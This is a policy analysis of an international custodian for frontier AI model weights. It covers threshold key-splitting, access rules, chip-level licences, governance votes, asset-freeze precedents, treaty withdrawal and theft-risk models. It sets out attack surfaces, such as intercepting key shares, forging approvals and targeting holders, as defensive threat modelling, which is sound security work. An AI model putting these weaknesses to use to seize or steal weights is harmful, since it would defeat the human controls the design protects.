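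Forethought's key rule is based on the number of countries, while its votes are mostly allocated by investment. The United States would have 52% of the votes, so no decision that needs a two-thirds majority could pass without it. Yet six other founders could combine their shares to unlock the weights against American wishes. Shamir's scheme can correct this by giving some holders more shares than others. If the United States had seven shares, the other eight founders had one each and the threshold were twelve, the United States and any five others could unlock the weights. Neither the United States alone nor the other eight together would have enough shares to do so.

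A pause agreement between rivals needs a different structure, because one side's allies could outnumber the other side in a simple count. The custodian could split the key into two numbers that add up to it, one for each bloc. In the small example, 12 and 10 would work, since 12 + 10 = 22, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 17. Each bloc would then divide its number among its members with a threshold scheme. Neither bloc could unlock the weights without the other, however many members it had.

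The custodian can replace all the shares without changing the key, by choosing a new random curve through the same secret. Shares from different curves do not combine, so a spy who stole three before a renewal and three afterwards could not recover the key. Renewal also makes the share held by a state that leaves the treaty useless, as long as the other states erase their old shares, because any six old shares can still recover the key.

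In Shamir's basic scheme, the person or machine that creates the key knows all of it, and a dishonest one could keep a copy. It could also hand out shares that are inconsistent, and the holders might not find out until they tried to unlock the model. Cryptographers have had ways since the 1980s for holders to check that their shares are consistent without revealing them, and since 1991 a way for a group to create a key jointly so that no member ever has the whole key. It would also be sensible to rehearse an unlocking with a dummy file before any depositor deletes its own copies.

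### What a divided key cannot protect

Shamir gives the example of a company whose cheques need three signatures. Three executives put their cards into a device, which rebuilds the signing key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The device contains no secret between uses, so nobody has to guard it then. A machine that unlocks model weights would also contain no secret until the sixth share went in. It would then contain the key, followed by the decrypted weights for as long as the model ran.

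A stolen key would open every encrypted copy of the same model, including one that a thief had taken years earlier. The custodian should therefore use a separate key for each model and checkpoint. In some threshold systems, each holder contributes a partial result and nobody rebuilds the key, but the process still leaves readable weights on a machine. Cryptographers can also compute on data without decrypting it, but the known methods are far too slow for a frontier model.

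States that agree to a one-week test are trusting the machine's operators for much longer than a week, because they cannot take back any copy the operators make. This weakens Forethought's defence against an American seizure, because American engineers could copy a model already running in a US data centre without anyone else's share of the key. The divided key would still protect backups, older versions and models that had not yet been run.

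Cutting the power helps, because a chip's working memory is erased and the operators would need six shares of the key to restart. But chips fail often, and nobody could run a large service that needed six governments' consent after every failure. The operators would want a usable key on site, which would defeat the purpose of dividing it.

### Which parts depend on other cryptography?

If a key is split with Shamir's scheme so that rebuilding it takes six shares, any five of them fit every possible key equally well, so no quantum computer or AI could work out the right one from those five. The rest of a custody system, however, depends on methods that somebody might break.

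| Part of the system | Method it needs | What an attacker could do if the method failed |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the key | Threshold scheme | Nothing, since no mathematical advance can break it |
| Encrypting the weights | A cipher such as AES, with one shared secret key | Read a stolen copy of the encrypted file |
| Sending shares to capitals | Public-key exchange, which lets strangers agree on a secret over an open line | Record the traffic and collect the shares |
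| Approving requests and software | Digital signatures | Forge a government's consent or install hostile code |
| Checking that a chip is genuine | Digital signatures | Get a fake machine to receive the key |
| Checking the deposited file | Hash function | Substitute another file |

AI has recently made some of these methods less certain. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and are keeping their methods secret. According to the statement, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods that NIST, the American standards agency, chose to withstand quantum computers. Both companies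 now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

The statement names no algorithms, so it leaves open whether anyone can break AES, the hash functions or any particular signature scheme. The recommended remedy is post-quantum cryptography, whose main standards replace public-key exchange and signatures, not ciphers like AES, so the weaknesses probably lie in public-key methods. If so, a stolen file of encrypted weights would stay unreadable, but an attacker might be able to intercept shares or forge approvals.

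Outside experts have tried to narrow down which public-key methods are affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, studied the National Security Agency's December 2 guidance, which told operators to look for certain methods, including all elliptic curves (a family of public-key methods) except the larger ones. Valsorda concludes that the widely used 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that RSA, an older public-key method, might still do as a stopgap. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident, because the agency's earlier guidance already specified the larger curves and long RSA keys. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects other hints, including advice from the head of Cloudflare to assume that RSA is affected too, and warns that these hints may not be based on inside knowledge. A custodian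 could avoid both families without settling the question.

The post-quantum methods also came into question on November 30, when Anthropic published papers describing a new quantum attack on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the attack gains an advantage only on versions far larger than those in use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by outside cryptographers, found that against the current standards the attack would need vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which are already impractical. NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it remained confident in the standards. Soghoian pointed out that this seemed to refer to the lattice papers and not to the secret findings, but the joint statement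 two days later explicitly covered the secret findings. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic is "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics for the longer term.

CIRG recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics and building systems in which engineers can quickly replace any one of them. A custodian could do both, and could avoid public-key methods in some parts of the system. For example, couriers could carry the shares to nine capitals in a day or two, which would also protect against spies who record encrypted traffic now and read it later. If someone had recorded six shares in transit, issuing new shares would not help, because the six old ones would still produce the key. The custodian would have to encrypt the weights again with a new key and destroy every copy encrypted with the old one.

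Signatures are harder to avoid, especially for chips. If the maker has built a signature scheme permanently into a chip, the custodian may have to replace the chip to change the scheme. States would also want models that can find weaknesses in cryptography to be among the first placed in custody. Those models could help someone attack the custodian's own protections, which is a good reason to use couriers, witnesses and locked rooms rather than cryptography wherever they are sufficient.

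### Who could use a model, and for what?

Proposals for international control contain little detail on access rules. Belfield expects independent safety testers to need structured access to models, and perhaps to the weights themselves. Forethought would require a two-thirds majority to deploy a model or release its weights. Neither describes a procedure. The table gives one set of rules that could work for a custodian whose key takes six of nine holders to use.

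| Purpose | Who asks | Who approves | What leaves the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Treaty inspectors or a national AI safety institute | Six holders for a testing period, then the custodian's director for each test | Scores and reviewed findings |
| Research | A university, company or public laboratory | Six holders for a research period, then a scientific panel for each project | Reviewed results, but no altered copy of the model |
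| Ordinary service | Licensed organisations | Six holders, for a fixed term | Answers, within a limit on outgoing data |
| Emergency defence | A government facing an attack | Six holders within hours, under criteria they agreed in advance | Repairs for the affected systems |
| Return to the depositor | The depositor or its government | Six holders, once the treaty's conditions for release are met | The encrypted file and its key |
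| Destruction | The depositor or any party | Six holders, although four could do it alone | Only the witnesses' record |

Negotiators might want to require three approvals for a safety test and eight for a return. A threshold scheme cannot do this, because the same key decrypts the weights for every purpose. If three states could rebuild the key to test a model, the same three could rebuild it to take the model. In the table, therefore, starting any session requires six holders, and staff make smaller decisions while the model runs inside a sealed machine. Guards and hardware would have to enforce a requirement for eight approvals before a return, because the threshold scheme could not.

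**Safety testing** sometimes requires more than asking a model questions. Testers have to fine-tune a model to find out whether doing so would remove its refusals, and they have to read the numbers that pass between its layers to study how it reaches an answer. They could send programs to the custodian, whose staff would check them, run them where the weights are held, and return only reviewed results. Staff would then wipe any altered version of the model. This would give Belfield's testers most of the benefit of having the weights without letting them take a copy. The depositor could ask reviewers to remove its trade secrets from a report, but it should not be able to stop a test.

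The scientific panel would have to decide which research projects the pause allows, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more capable. The panel would also need to cap the total amount of text each project takes out, since a project that collected enough of the model's answers could use them to train another model (distillation).

In an **emergency**, the main difficulty is sharing the results fairly. Suppose a government asks a deposited model to find the flaws that attackers are exploiting in its power grid. Until engineers repair those flaws, the list is just as useful for attacking other countries' grids. Anthropic and OpenAI took their findings on cryptography to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. A custodian answerable to both the US and Chinese governments could not favor one of them in this way.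 It could send all parties the repairs at the same time without describing the flaws, but a skilled team can often work out a flaw from its repair.

Speed is also a problem. Governments could station officers with key shares near the vault so that the weights could be unlocked within hours. But anyone who captured the officers would have the shares, so most states would probably prefer to keep their shares at home and accept a slower unlocking.

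A **return** is the only case in which the whole model leaves custody, and nobody can undo it. Rivals would want their own models back on the same day. The treaty would also have to specify who receives the weights if the depositor has gone bankrupt or changed owners during the pause.

**Destruction** is technically easy. If four of the nine holders erase their shares, the remaining five cannot rebuild the key, and every encrypted copy becomes useless at once, including copies nobody knew about. Four states could do this without a vote. Proving destruction is much harder, because a state that claims to have erased its share may have kept it. A rival would be convinced only if it trusted that at least four holders had erased their shares, or if its own inspectors watched the custodian shred every drive that held the encrypted file. Neither would help if the depositor had hidden a copy.

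### Could a custodian serve a billion people?

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September. Suppose each of them received 20 answers a week, each 500 tokens long. The average load would be

1.2 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 20 × 500 ÷ 604,800 seconds ≈ 20 million tokens per second.

At 2,000 tokens a second per chip, the rate that Cankaya and colleagues assume, this would take about 10,000 chips, or perhaps 30,000 at busy times. If one user in twenty also had an AI agent that worked through long tasks on its own and produced a million tokens a week, the service would need another 50,000 chips on average. These are rough figures for one company, and larger models would produce fewer tokens per chip. Still, one very large data centre might be able to run the service.

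International custody could not securely support a service for a billion people. The chat service alone would send out about 40 megabytes a second, so every 14 hours it would send as much data as a two-terabyte model contains. Companies also spread their services over many data centres, partly to keep them running if one fails. Each site would need decrypted weights and its own guards from rival states. Ten sites would need 3,000 guards, based on the earlier estimate of 300 for one running facility. A single site would be easier to guard, but a power cut or a dispute between the guarding states could stop the service for everyone.

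Many customers would not want to use models held in international custody. A bank or hospital that now sends confidential records to an American company would have to send them to a building where staff from several governments operate the machines. Hardware that keeps requests encrypted until they reach the chip would help, but customers would have to trust that those same governments could not defeat it. The custodian would also have to watch for abuse, set prices and decide which countries' laws apply to the models' answers.

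Hosted use therefore looks realistic for a few hundred or a few thousand vetted users, such as safety researchers, public laboratories and teams that defend critical infrastructure. Forethought can plan for broader access because its project would have data centres in many member countries and would trust those countries to host them, but rivals under a pause would not have that trust.

The public could keep using models that stay outside custody. A treaty could place the strongest and the unreleased models in custody and let companies continue to serve any model that an open-weight one already matches. Open-weight models are about three months behind the strongest ones, so most people would lose little. The restriction would mainly hurt customers who depend on the best models, for instance in science and software, and the companies that sell to them.

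### Control built into the chips

States could also leave the weights in many data centres and share control of the chips. In *Part III* of a report on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose adding a second processor to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant case. This processor could prove what the chip had done and, in stricter versions, block forbidden work.

The simplest form of shared control is an operating licence. A chip would stop working unless it regularly received a signed permission, and each bloc could withhold its permission from the others' chips. A veto limited to new kinds of training runs, or to much larger deployments, would do less damage but would be harder to build. Aarne and Petrie see the veto as a way for a state that is behind to negotiate for a slower pace or a share of the technology, and they do not expect states to use it regularly.

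The same hardware could let a model's owner share it without revealing the weights. The owner would send the model to protected chips in other countries, where users could run it privately but could not extract the weights or remove the safeguards. Ordinary data centres could then serve the public, and a hospital could use the model without sending its records abroad. In this version the owner could not take the model back, which would reassure receiving countries but make a later pause harder to enforce. A rule that forced companies to share a model before using it would be difficult to set up without a trusted third party similar to an escrow provider, so states might still need a custodian.

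Licences could apply Forethought's two-thirds rule for as long as a model runs, not just when its weights are unlocked. Each chip would need signatures from six of the nine founders every month, and it would stop if four refused. The signatures would have to use methods that the December findings do not affect.

Rivals would first have to trust the added processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs could each design one, and the device would lock itself if the two processors' outputs differed. Each bloc could also supply a protective case, with one case inside the other. A third country could then trust the device as long as it believed the two blocs were not colluding. Aarne and Petrie hope the added overhead would be modest, for example a rise from 5% to 10%.

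This approach is more convincing for limiting training than for protecting weights. A forbidden training run needs a large number of compromised chips, while a thief may need only one to extract a model. Aarne and Petrie would have inspectors examine a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If an attacker had altered 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one would be

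1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 63%.

If the attacker had altered a single device, the chance would be 0.1%. Chips already in data centres also lack the extra processor, so a pause that began in 2027 would have to rely on other protections for most of the world's computing.

The length of the licences would also involve a compromise between security and reliability. With monthly licences, a government that took over a data centre could use the model for perhaps four weeks before the current licence ran out. With daily licences it would have only hours, but a cut cable or a public holiday in a few capitals could shut down every service that used the chips.

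## Who would govern the custodian, and what would stop a seizure?

The governments behind a custodian would have to agree on who may order a release of the weights, and also prepare for a member that ignores the agreement and seizes them. Voting rules cannot stop a host state from sending soldiers to take the weights, but encryption can stop it from using them as long as the keys are in other countries. The people who control the votes should therefore also control the keys, but under Forethought's plan they would not.

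### Votes and keys in Forethought's plan

Forethought would allocate votes by equity, meaning each member's share of the investment. The United States would have 52%. The eight other founders would have 15% between them, or a little under 2% each. Countries that agree not to train frontier models would share 10%, and later investors could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. These include deploying a model, releasing its weights, choosing the company that builds it and amending the treaty. The United States could veto any of these, but it would need another 14.7 points to pass one. The eight other founders together would bring it to 67%, a third of a point above the threshold. If one of them refused, the United States would need votes from other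 shareholders.

This arithmetic assumes that every share carries a vote. But companies may buy equity without getting a vote, and nobody would yet have bought the last 23% when the project began. The American share of the votes depends on whose equity counts:

| Whose equity counts | Total points | American share | Two-thirds without any other member? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 100 | 52% | No |
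| Founders and later buyers, if all the buyers are countries | 90 | 57.8% | No |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

Forethought's summary gives the United States 52% of the votes, which matches only the first row. The draft treaty in the appendix does not specify how to count unsold or non-voting equity.

The summary also requires at least two-thirds of the founders to agree to any major decision, so the United States would always need five partners. The draft treaty omits this condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Amending the treaty is a major decision, so an American government that held two-thirds of the votes at the start could rewrite the rules before any other investor joined. Negotiators could prevent this by restoring the founders' condition and counting unsold equity when calculating the two-thirds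 of votes.

Decrypting the weights depends on how many countries agree, regardless of their equity. Six of the smaller founders, which together hold only about 11% of the project, could therefore decrypt the model without the United States, although they would have no legal right to deploy it. The United States could not decrypt the model without five partners, even if it had won a vote to deploy it.

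Forethought's list of major decisions also omits several that would matter to a custodian, such as appointing the head of security, choosing the guards and moving the weights to another site. The United States could apparently make those decisions on its own.

### A council of two or a board of thirty-five

Scher and colleagues would put an Executive Council in charge of their agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The council could later admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI. Scher and colleagues want the council to reflect who leads in AI, and they keep it small because the agreement is easier to change when fewer parties have to consent.

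If the custodian had two member countries, both would presumably have to agree to any decision. A deadlock would then leave the weights locked, which is the right default during a pause. But a deadlock would be dangerous if the custodian urgently had to replace a stolen key, so the director should be able to take protective steps without a vote. Other countries would be unable to stop the two members from agreeing to release both countries' models to themselves.

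The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members. The countries with the most advanced nuclear technology keep their seats in practice, and the full membership elects the other 22. Each board member has one vote and none has a veto. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations by 19 votes to 3, with China and Russia among the three. Both could accept losing that vote because the decision concerned another country's uranium. Neither they nor the United States would deposit a frontier model if 19 other governments could vote to release it.

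A custodian could use different rules for different decisions. A broad board could approve budgets and inspection reports by majority, while a release would need approval from the United States, China and several other members. Either the United States or China could end a session on its own, which would make the weights easier to lock than to unlock.

### Venezuela's gold: who speaks for the depositor?

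All these rules assume that everyone knows which government represents each member. The Bank of England has faced a case where that was unclear, and has withheld about 31 tonnes of Venezuelan gold, worth about $4 billion, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Venezuela seeks to transfer disputed UK gold reserves to New York*. The dispute began in early 2019, when Britain joined dozens of countries in backing the opposition leader Juan Guaidó against President Nicolás Maduro. The United States captured Maduro in January 2026, but the gold stayed in London. The bank said in September that it could not act until a British court decided who had authority over the account.

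In August the Venezuelan government and part of the opposition agreed to claim the gold together, as MercoPress' *Venezuela's government and opposition agree to renew the Supreme Court* (2026) reports. In September the *Financial Times* reported that they were close to a deal to move it to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Under the deal, the interim government would legally control the gold and could borrow against it, but could not sell it immediately.

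That deal had not freed the gold by late October, when the interim president, Delcy Rodríguez, demanded its return (Jamaica Observer, *Venezuelan leader demands Bank of England return gold*, 2026). A British ruling that recognises the opposition's authority over the gold still blocked its release (Perfil, *Venezuela exigió al Banco de Inglaterra la devolución inmediata de sus reservas*, 2026). On November 23 the two delegations announced a roadmap that includes meetings with senior British officials (De La Cruz, *Delegations for National Dialogue define roadmap to recover Venezuelan gold*, 2026). As of November 29, a senior British official was due to visit to discuss the gold (Rojas, *Alto funcionario británico vendrá por asunto del oro*, 2026), but the court decision still prevented Venezuela from accessing it.

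The bank kept the gold safe for almost eight years, but a change in British foreign policy left it unsure whom it was keeping the gold for. A custodian of weights would have the same problem after a coup or a disputed election in a depositor's country. If the custodian had immunity from the host country's courts, it could not leave the decision to a judge as the bank did. The treaty could instead require it to deal with whichever government holds the country's seat in the UN General Assembly.

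If the aim is a pause, a frozen deposit is fairly harmless, because nobody runs the model in the meantime. A frozen key share would be worse, since the other members might need it to unlock somebody else's model.

### Russia's reserves: what a host can do without confiscating anything

The European Union froze the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. Most of the money is at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments. Euroclear had €204 billion of sanctioned Russian assets on its balance sheet at the end of September, according to РИА Новости's *Euroclear на конец сентября хранил 204 миллиарда евро российских активов* (2026). The freeze now has no end date, according to *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

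European governments have used the income from the Russian reserves but not the reserves themselves. Zoria (2026) reports in *Belgium points Ukraine to next year's European loan* that earnings on the money back an earlier loan to Ukraine, while one government's objections protect the principal. According to Euronews' *Four EU countries renew push to use Russian assets to support Ukraine* (2026), four EU countries tried again in August to use the principal, and Belgium resisted. An EU summit ended on November 27 without a new Ukraine loan. Eyal (2026) writes in *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall* that the use of Russian assets was still disputed and that leaders hoped for a loan deal in mid-December.

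A host state could take a deposited model's answers while leaving its weights untouched, just as Europe has taken the interest and left the principal. A treaty should therefore forbid any use of the model that the members have not approved, as well as the removal or copying of its weights.

The custodian can become a party to the dispute. A Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay more than $250 billion in damages, and Euroclear sued in Belgium to block the ruling, according to The Moscow Times' *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026). In November, Russia's central bank asked a Belgian court to send a bailiff for documents that the bank said could show Euroclear and EU institutions had coordinated a rule change, The Brussels Times' *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents* (2026) reports. Euroclear's chief executive has warned that handing over Russia's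 assets could bankrupt the company, according to Москва 24's *Глава Euroclear Урбен предупредила о риске банкротства из-за передачи активов РФ* (2026). A weights custodian should keep its own money and property out of countries whose models it holds, so that an angry depositor has little to seize.

Belgium's resistance is mildly encouraging because it suggests that a host held responsible for a deposit may protect it even from the host's own allies. But while frozen money can be returned to its owner with interest, a host that had copied a model could return the file and still keep the copy.

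### How well would the defences against a host work?

Forethought does not specify whether one leader acting alone could use the **kill switches** to shut down a data centre. Suppose each of nine leaders had an independent 1% chance a year of triggering a shutdown wrongly, perhaps because of a hacked account or an unrelated quarrel. If one leader were enough, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown would be

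1 − 0.99<sup>9</sup> ≈ 8.6% a year.

If two leaders had to act, it would fall to about 0.3%. But they would have to reach each other and agree while soldiers were in the building. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) mentions an arrangement of this kind, in which a set number of parties could together disable critical AI hardware remotely.

A host planning a seizure would probably begin by cutting the switch's connection. The switch would therefore have to stop the machines whenever its signal disappeared, so a broken cable would stop them too. Leaders might also hesitate to use it, because shutting down a public service would cut off hospitals and companies in their own countries and provoke the host. The threat is more believable if only a few hundred testers use the model.

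**Distributed sites** make it harder to seize the whole project. Forethought would put half the project's computing outside the United States. Bostrom would also spread data centres across countries, and adds that other host countries could seize those on their own territory as a last resort. This protects computing power better than it protects weights, because a thief needs access to only one site with a readable copy.

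The number of sites matters differently for a stored model. Suppose a vault has a 1% chance each year that its host seizes it or a disaster destroys it. Over ten years,

chance of losing a single vault = 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 9.6%,

chance of losing all of three vaults = 0.096<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.09%,

chance of losing at least one of three = 1 − 0.99<sup>30</sup> ≈ 26%.

If the files are encrypted, three vaults are clearly better, because the custodian almost certainly keeps a copy and a seizure yields only scrambled data. For a running model, three vaults are worse, because losing any one site may mean losing the weights. These figures don't account for a major war, which could affect all three vaults at once.

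**Divided keys** are the best protection for a stored model, because a host that seized the model could not use it. The drawback is that any four of the nine founding governments in Forethought's proposal could keep the model locked. Four governments are unlikely to lose their shares of the key by accident, but a diplomatic crisis could easily lead four allies to withhold theirs together, perhaps just when others wanted the model for an emergency.

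A custodian that only stores weights could rely on divided keys and several vaults, and would hardly need kill switches. Once a model is running, divided keys no longer protect that copy and extra sites add risk. Kill switches are then the main defence left, although they are the most likely of the three to interrupt the service.

### Does a departing state get its weights back?

Pause agreements would probably allow states to leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits on training. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could also leave early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

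Finke bases the four-month notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so signatories that gave notice when construction began could resume work in time to stay ahead. The period is fairly short, in the 28th percentile of 86 earlier agreements. The New START nuclear treaty required three months' notice, its predecessor START required six months, the Paris climate agreement requires a year, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years. If no outside country could develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

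Forethought's draft has no withdrawal clause. Without one, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would let a member leave only if all the others consented, if the parties had meant to allow it, or if the nature of the treaty implied such a right. A departing founder would have no weights to reclaim, because the project would own the models.

Under a pause, however, the departing state or its companies would want their own models back. If the custodian returned only those, the departing state would get a head start while everyone else's models stayed locked. If it refused, that state would call it confiscation, and governments that foresaw this might never deposit anything. A refusal would most hurt countries with few chips, because they would need years to train a replacement.

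When a state withdraws, the fairest rule is probably to return every depositor's models on the same day, at the end of the notice period. The departing state would gain no lead, and the others would have four months to prepare. But one departure could end custody for everyone. The treaty could limit that risk by requiring the return of all models only when a state with frontier models leaves. If any other state left, the models would stay in custody and the remaining members would replace the key shares.

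A dispute over a party's reasons for leaving would be harder to contain. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a clause that allowed withdrawal after extraordinary events. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many of the other parties still do not accept that it has left. Diplomats can leave such a dispute open for decades, but a custodian must either hand over the weights on the last day of the notice period or keep them. The treaty should therefore make the return automatic on that day, whatever the other parties think of the reasons, and rely on the four months of warning to protect them.

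The question also becomes less important as training methods improve. In the earlier example, a party with 10,000 chips needed eight years to replace a model, but at the same threefold yearly improvement it would need about 12 days by the end of Finke's five years.

A host state should have to give more notice than a depositor. Four months is very little time to find another country, negotiate an agreement with it and move a guarded vault there. Kazakhstan has to give a year's notice to end its fuel bank agreement, which seems a sensible minimum.

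### Would a custodian have too much power?

An institution that held every leading model would be a tempting target for anyone who wanted to dominate their own country or others. Forethought shares this concern, and Finke points out that a global development project could become powerful relative to any single signatory, which would make states reluctant to create one. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would create some paths to authoritarian rule, though they consider the current course riskier.

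Forethought replies that the members of a coalition check each other. Each country fears that the others will disempower it, so it will insist on safeguards. Few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, and the median leader in a group is much less likely to want this than a randomly chosen one. If each of nine leaders had an independent 10% chance of wanting such power, the chance that at least five of them did would be about 0.09%, less than a hundredth of the risk with a single leader.

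The calculation is too optimistic, because the same political movements can win elections in several allied countries at once. It also assumes equal votes, but Forethought's plan gives the United States 52% of the vote, so the American president decides ordinary matters regardless of how the median leader votes. The argument supports the key rule, which treats the founders equally, much better than it supports the voting rule.

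The members of a pause agreement would include rivals that don't trust each other's political systems. This would make a joint seizure of power less likely, although the United States and China might still find it convenient to keep everyone else out. The danger also depends on what the custodian does. If it only stores encrypted files, it can withhold or destroy models but can't use them without the key holders' cooperation. A custodian that runs models for governments and companies could favour some users and read everyone's requests.

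### Bostrom's alternative: shares instead of custody

Bostrom would leave the weights with private companies rather than an international body. Under "open global investment", one or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares to investors worldwide, including foreign governments. Even the host state's rivals could buy them, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Some shares might carry far more votes than others, and the company could reserve those for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. The host government would still regulate the company and could halt development of an unsafe model, but it would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreign shareholders to sell.

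Bostrom thinks established property law may hold up better than an institution invented for AGI. Wide ownership would give powerful people in many countries a personal reason to defend the company against expropriation, and would let rivals share the profits without having to race. This arrangement could also begin at once, since companies and stock markets already exist. An international project might take years to negotiate and would struggle to keep secrets if it drew its staff from nearly 200 countries.

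Wide shareholding would be unequal, but Bostrom estimates that it would be less unequal than an American government project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. On the Gini scale, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means one person owns everything, global share ownership scores about 0.90 to 0.92 and the government project about 0.96.

The gold and the Russian reserves are evidence against relying on property rights across borders. In both cases the foreign owner lost the use of its property when relations changed, and a Chinese fund with shares in an American AI company would run the same risk. But Russia's principal is still intact more than four years later, partly because a European government resisted using it, so property rights evidently still offer some protection after relations change.

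The larger weakness for a pause is that shareholders do not control the weights. The American order of June 2026 cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models overnight, and foreign investors could not have prevented it by holding shares. Bostrom accepts that China might continue its own programme even if it had invested heavily in American companies. Wide ownership could also make a pause harder to agree on. Bostrom wants political and economic elites in many countries to have a financial stake in the success of AI companies, and a long halt would cost them a great deal of money.

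## Would the custodian become the most attractive target for theft?

A custodian that held the strongest models of several countries would probably be the most attractive target for AI thieves. Custody would still lower the risk of theft if the companies that made the models gave up their own copies and the vault were several times harder to rob than a company. A vault of encrypted files with the keys held in other countries could plausibly be that secure. A building that runs the models for outside users might not be, especially now that AI systems can break into well-defended networks without human help.

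### One vault or five laboratories

Critics can object that custody puts all the weights worth stealing in one place, and supporters can reply that one site is easier to guard than five. A simple risk model shows when each side is right. Its numbers are illustrative because nobody has published good estimates of these risks.

Five laboratories each hold one frontier model, and each has an independent 10% chance of losing it to a thief in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is

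1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 41%,

and the expected loss is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 models. Now put all five models in one vault, and assume that a thief who gets in takes everything. If the vault's yearly risk is *q*, the chance of any theft is *q* and the expected loss is 5*q* models. The vault therefore lowers the chance of any theft if its risk is below 41%, but it lowers the expected loss only if its risk is below 10%.

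| Arrangement | Chance of at least one theft in a year | Expected number of models stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Five laboratories at 10% each | 41% | 0.5 |
| One vault at 5% | 5% | 0.25 |
| One vault at 10% | 10% | 0.5 |
| One vault at 20% | 20% | 1 |
| One vault at 10%, and the laboratories keep copies | 47% | 0.95 |

Compared with five laboratories that each face a 10% risk of theft, a vault with a 20% risk makes a theft about half as likely but doubles the expected number of models stolen. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the thief wants. A government planning a breakout may need only one frontier model and gain little from the other four. The chance of any theft is then the better measure, and by that measure the vault is much safer. But a theft from the vault would always include the best model, which a theft from a single laboratory usually would not. If the best model is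 far ahead of the rest, the vault is an improvement only if its risk is below the 10% that this model faced in its own laboratory. A theft from the vault would also harm every depositor at once, which might end the pause.

If the laboratories keep copies, the vault is just a sixth place to rob, and the chance of at least one theft rises to

1 − 0.9<sup>6</sup> ≈ 47%.

Even a perfect vault would leave the risk at 41%. All the benefit in this model comes from deleting the other copies, which is the part of custody inspectors are least able to verify.

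### What if attackers go where the models are?

The calculation treats each site's risk as fixed, but attackers choose their targets. A laboratory's 10% risk might come from two serious attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of success. If the attackers redirected all ten attempts at the vault, and the vault were no better defended than a laboratory, the chance of a theft would be

1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 40%.

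That is about the same as for the five laboratories together, but a successful thief would get five models, so the expected loss would rise from 0.5 to 2. To bring it back to 0.5, the chance of success per attempt would have to fall from 5% to about 1%, making the vault roughly five times as hard to rob as a laboratory.

Assuming that the laboratories' risks are independent also makes custody look better than it is. Laboratories buy similar chips and run some of the same software, so one newly discovered flaw might let a thief into several of them. If about half of each laboratory's risk came from a flaw all five shared, the chance of at least one theft would be about 27%. If all of the risk came from such a flaw, the chance would be only 10%, and the vault's risk would have to be lower than that for custody to be safer on either measure.

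A fivefold improvement is still plausible. Gekker and colleagues note that AI laboratories face threats from states that no single company can handle alone, and that some security measures are too expensive to justify commercially. Several governments could pay for those measures together. The experts in that study ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as their top priority. A theft from a joint vault would wrong every depositor, and a thief might fear their combined response more than legal action by a single company.

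### Stealing the key, or destroying it

A thief who takes an encrypted deposit also needs its key. Under the six-of-nine split described earlier, that means shares from six holders, while a saboteur has to destroy only four. If each holder has the same independent risk of losing its share in a given year, the binomial formula gives these results:

| Yearly risk for each holder | Thief obtains at least six shares | Saboteur destroys at least four |
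|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.006% | 0.8% |
| 25% | 1% | 17% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% |

A divided key is thus an extremely strong defence if most holders are careful, but a weak one otherwise. A 50% risk of theft isn't absurd for a small government that a leading intelligence service has targeted.

Replacing the shares every month would make theft much less likely. A yearly risk of 50% is about 5.6% a month, and the chance that a thief obtains six shares in the same month is about 0.003% a year. This assumes that the thief has to break in again after each replacement. An intruder who stayed hidden in a government's network could collect each new share as it arrived, so holders should keep the shares off networks.

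Common weaknesses matter even more here than for the laboratories. If all nine governments bought the same storage device and a thief had a 1% chance of finding a way into it, the risk would be about 150 times that from separate thefts with a 10% chance of success each. The treaty should require holders to use devices from different makers.

### Attacks on international bodies

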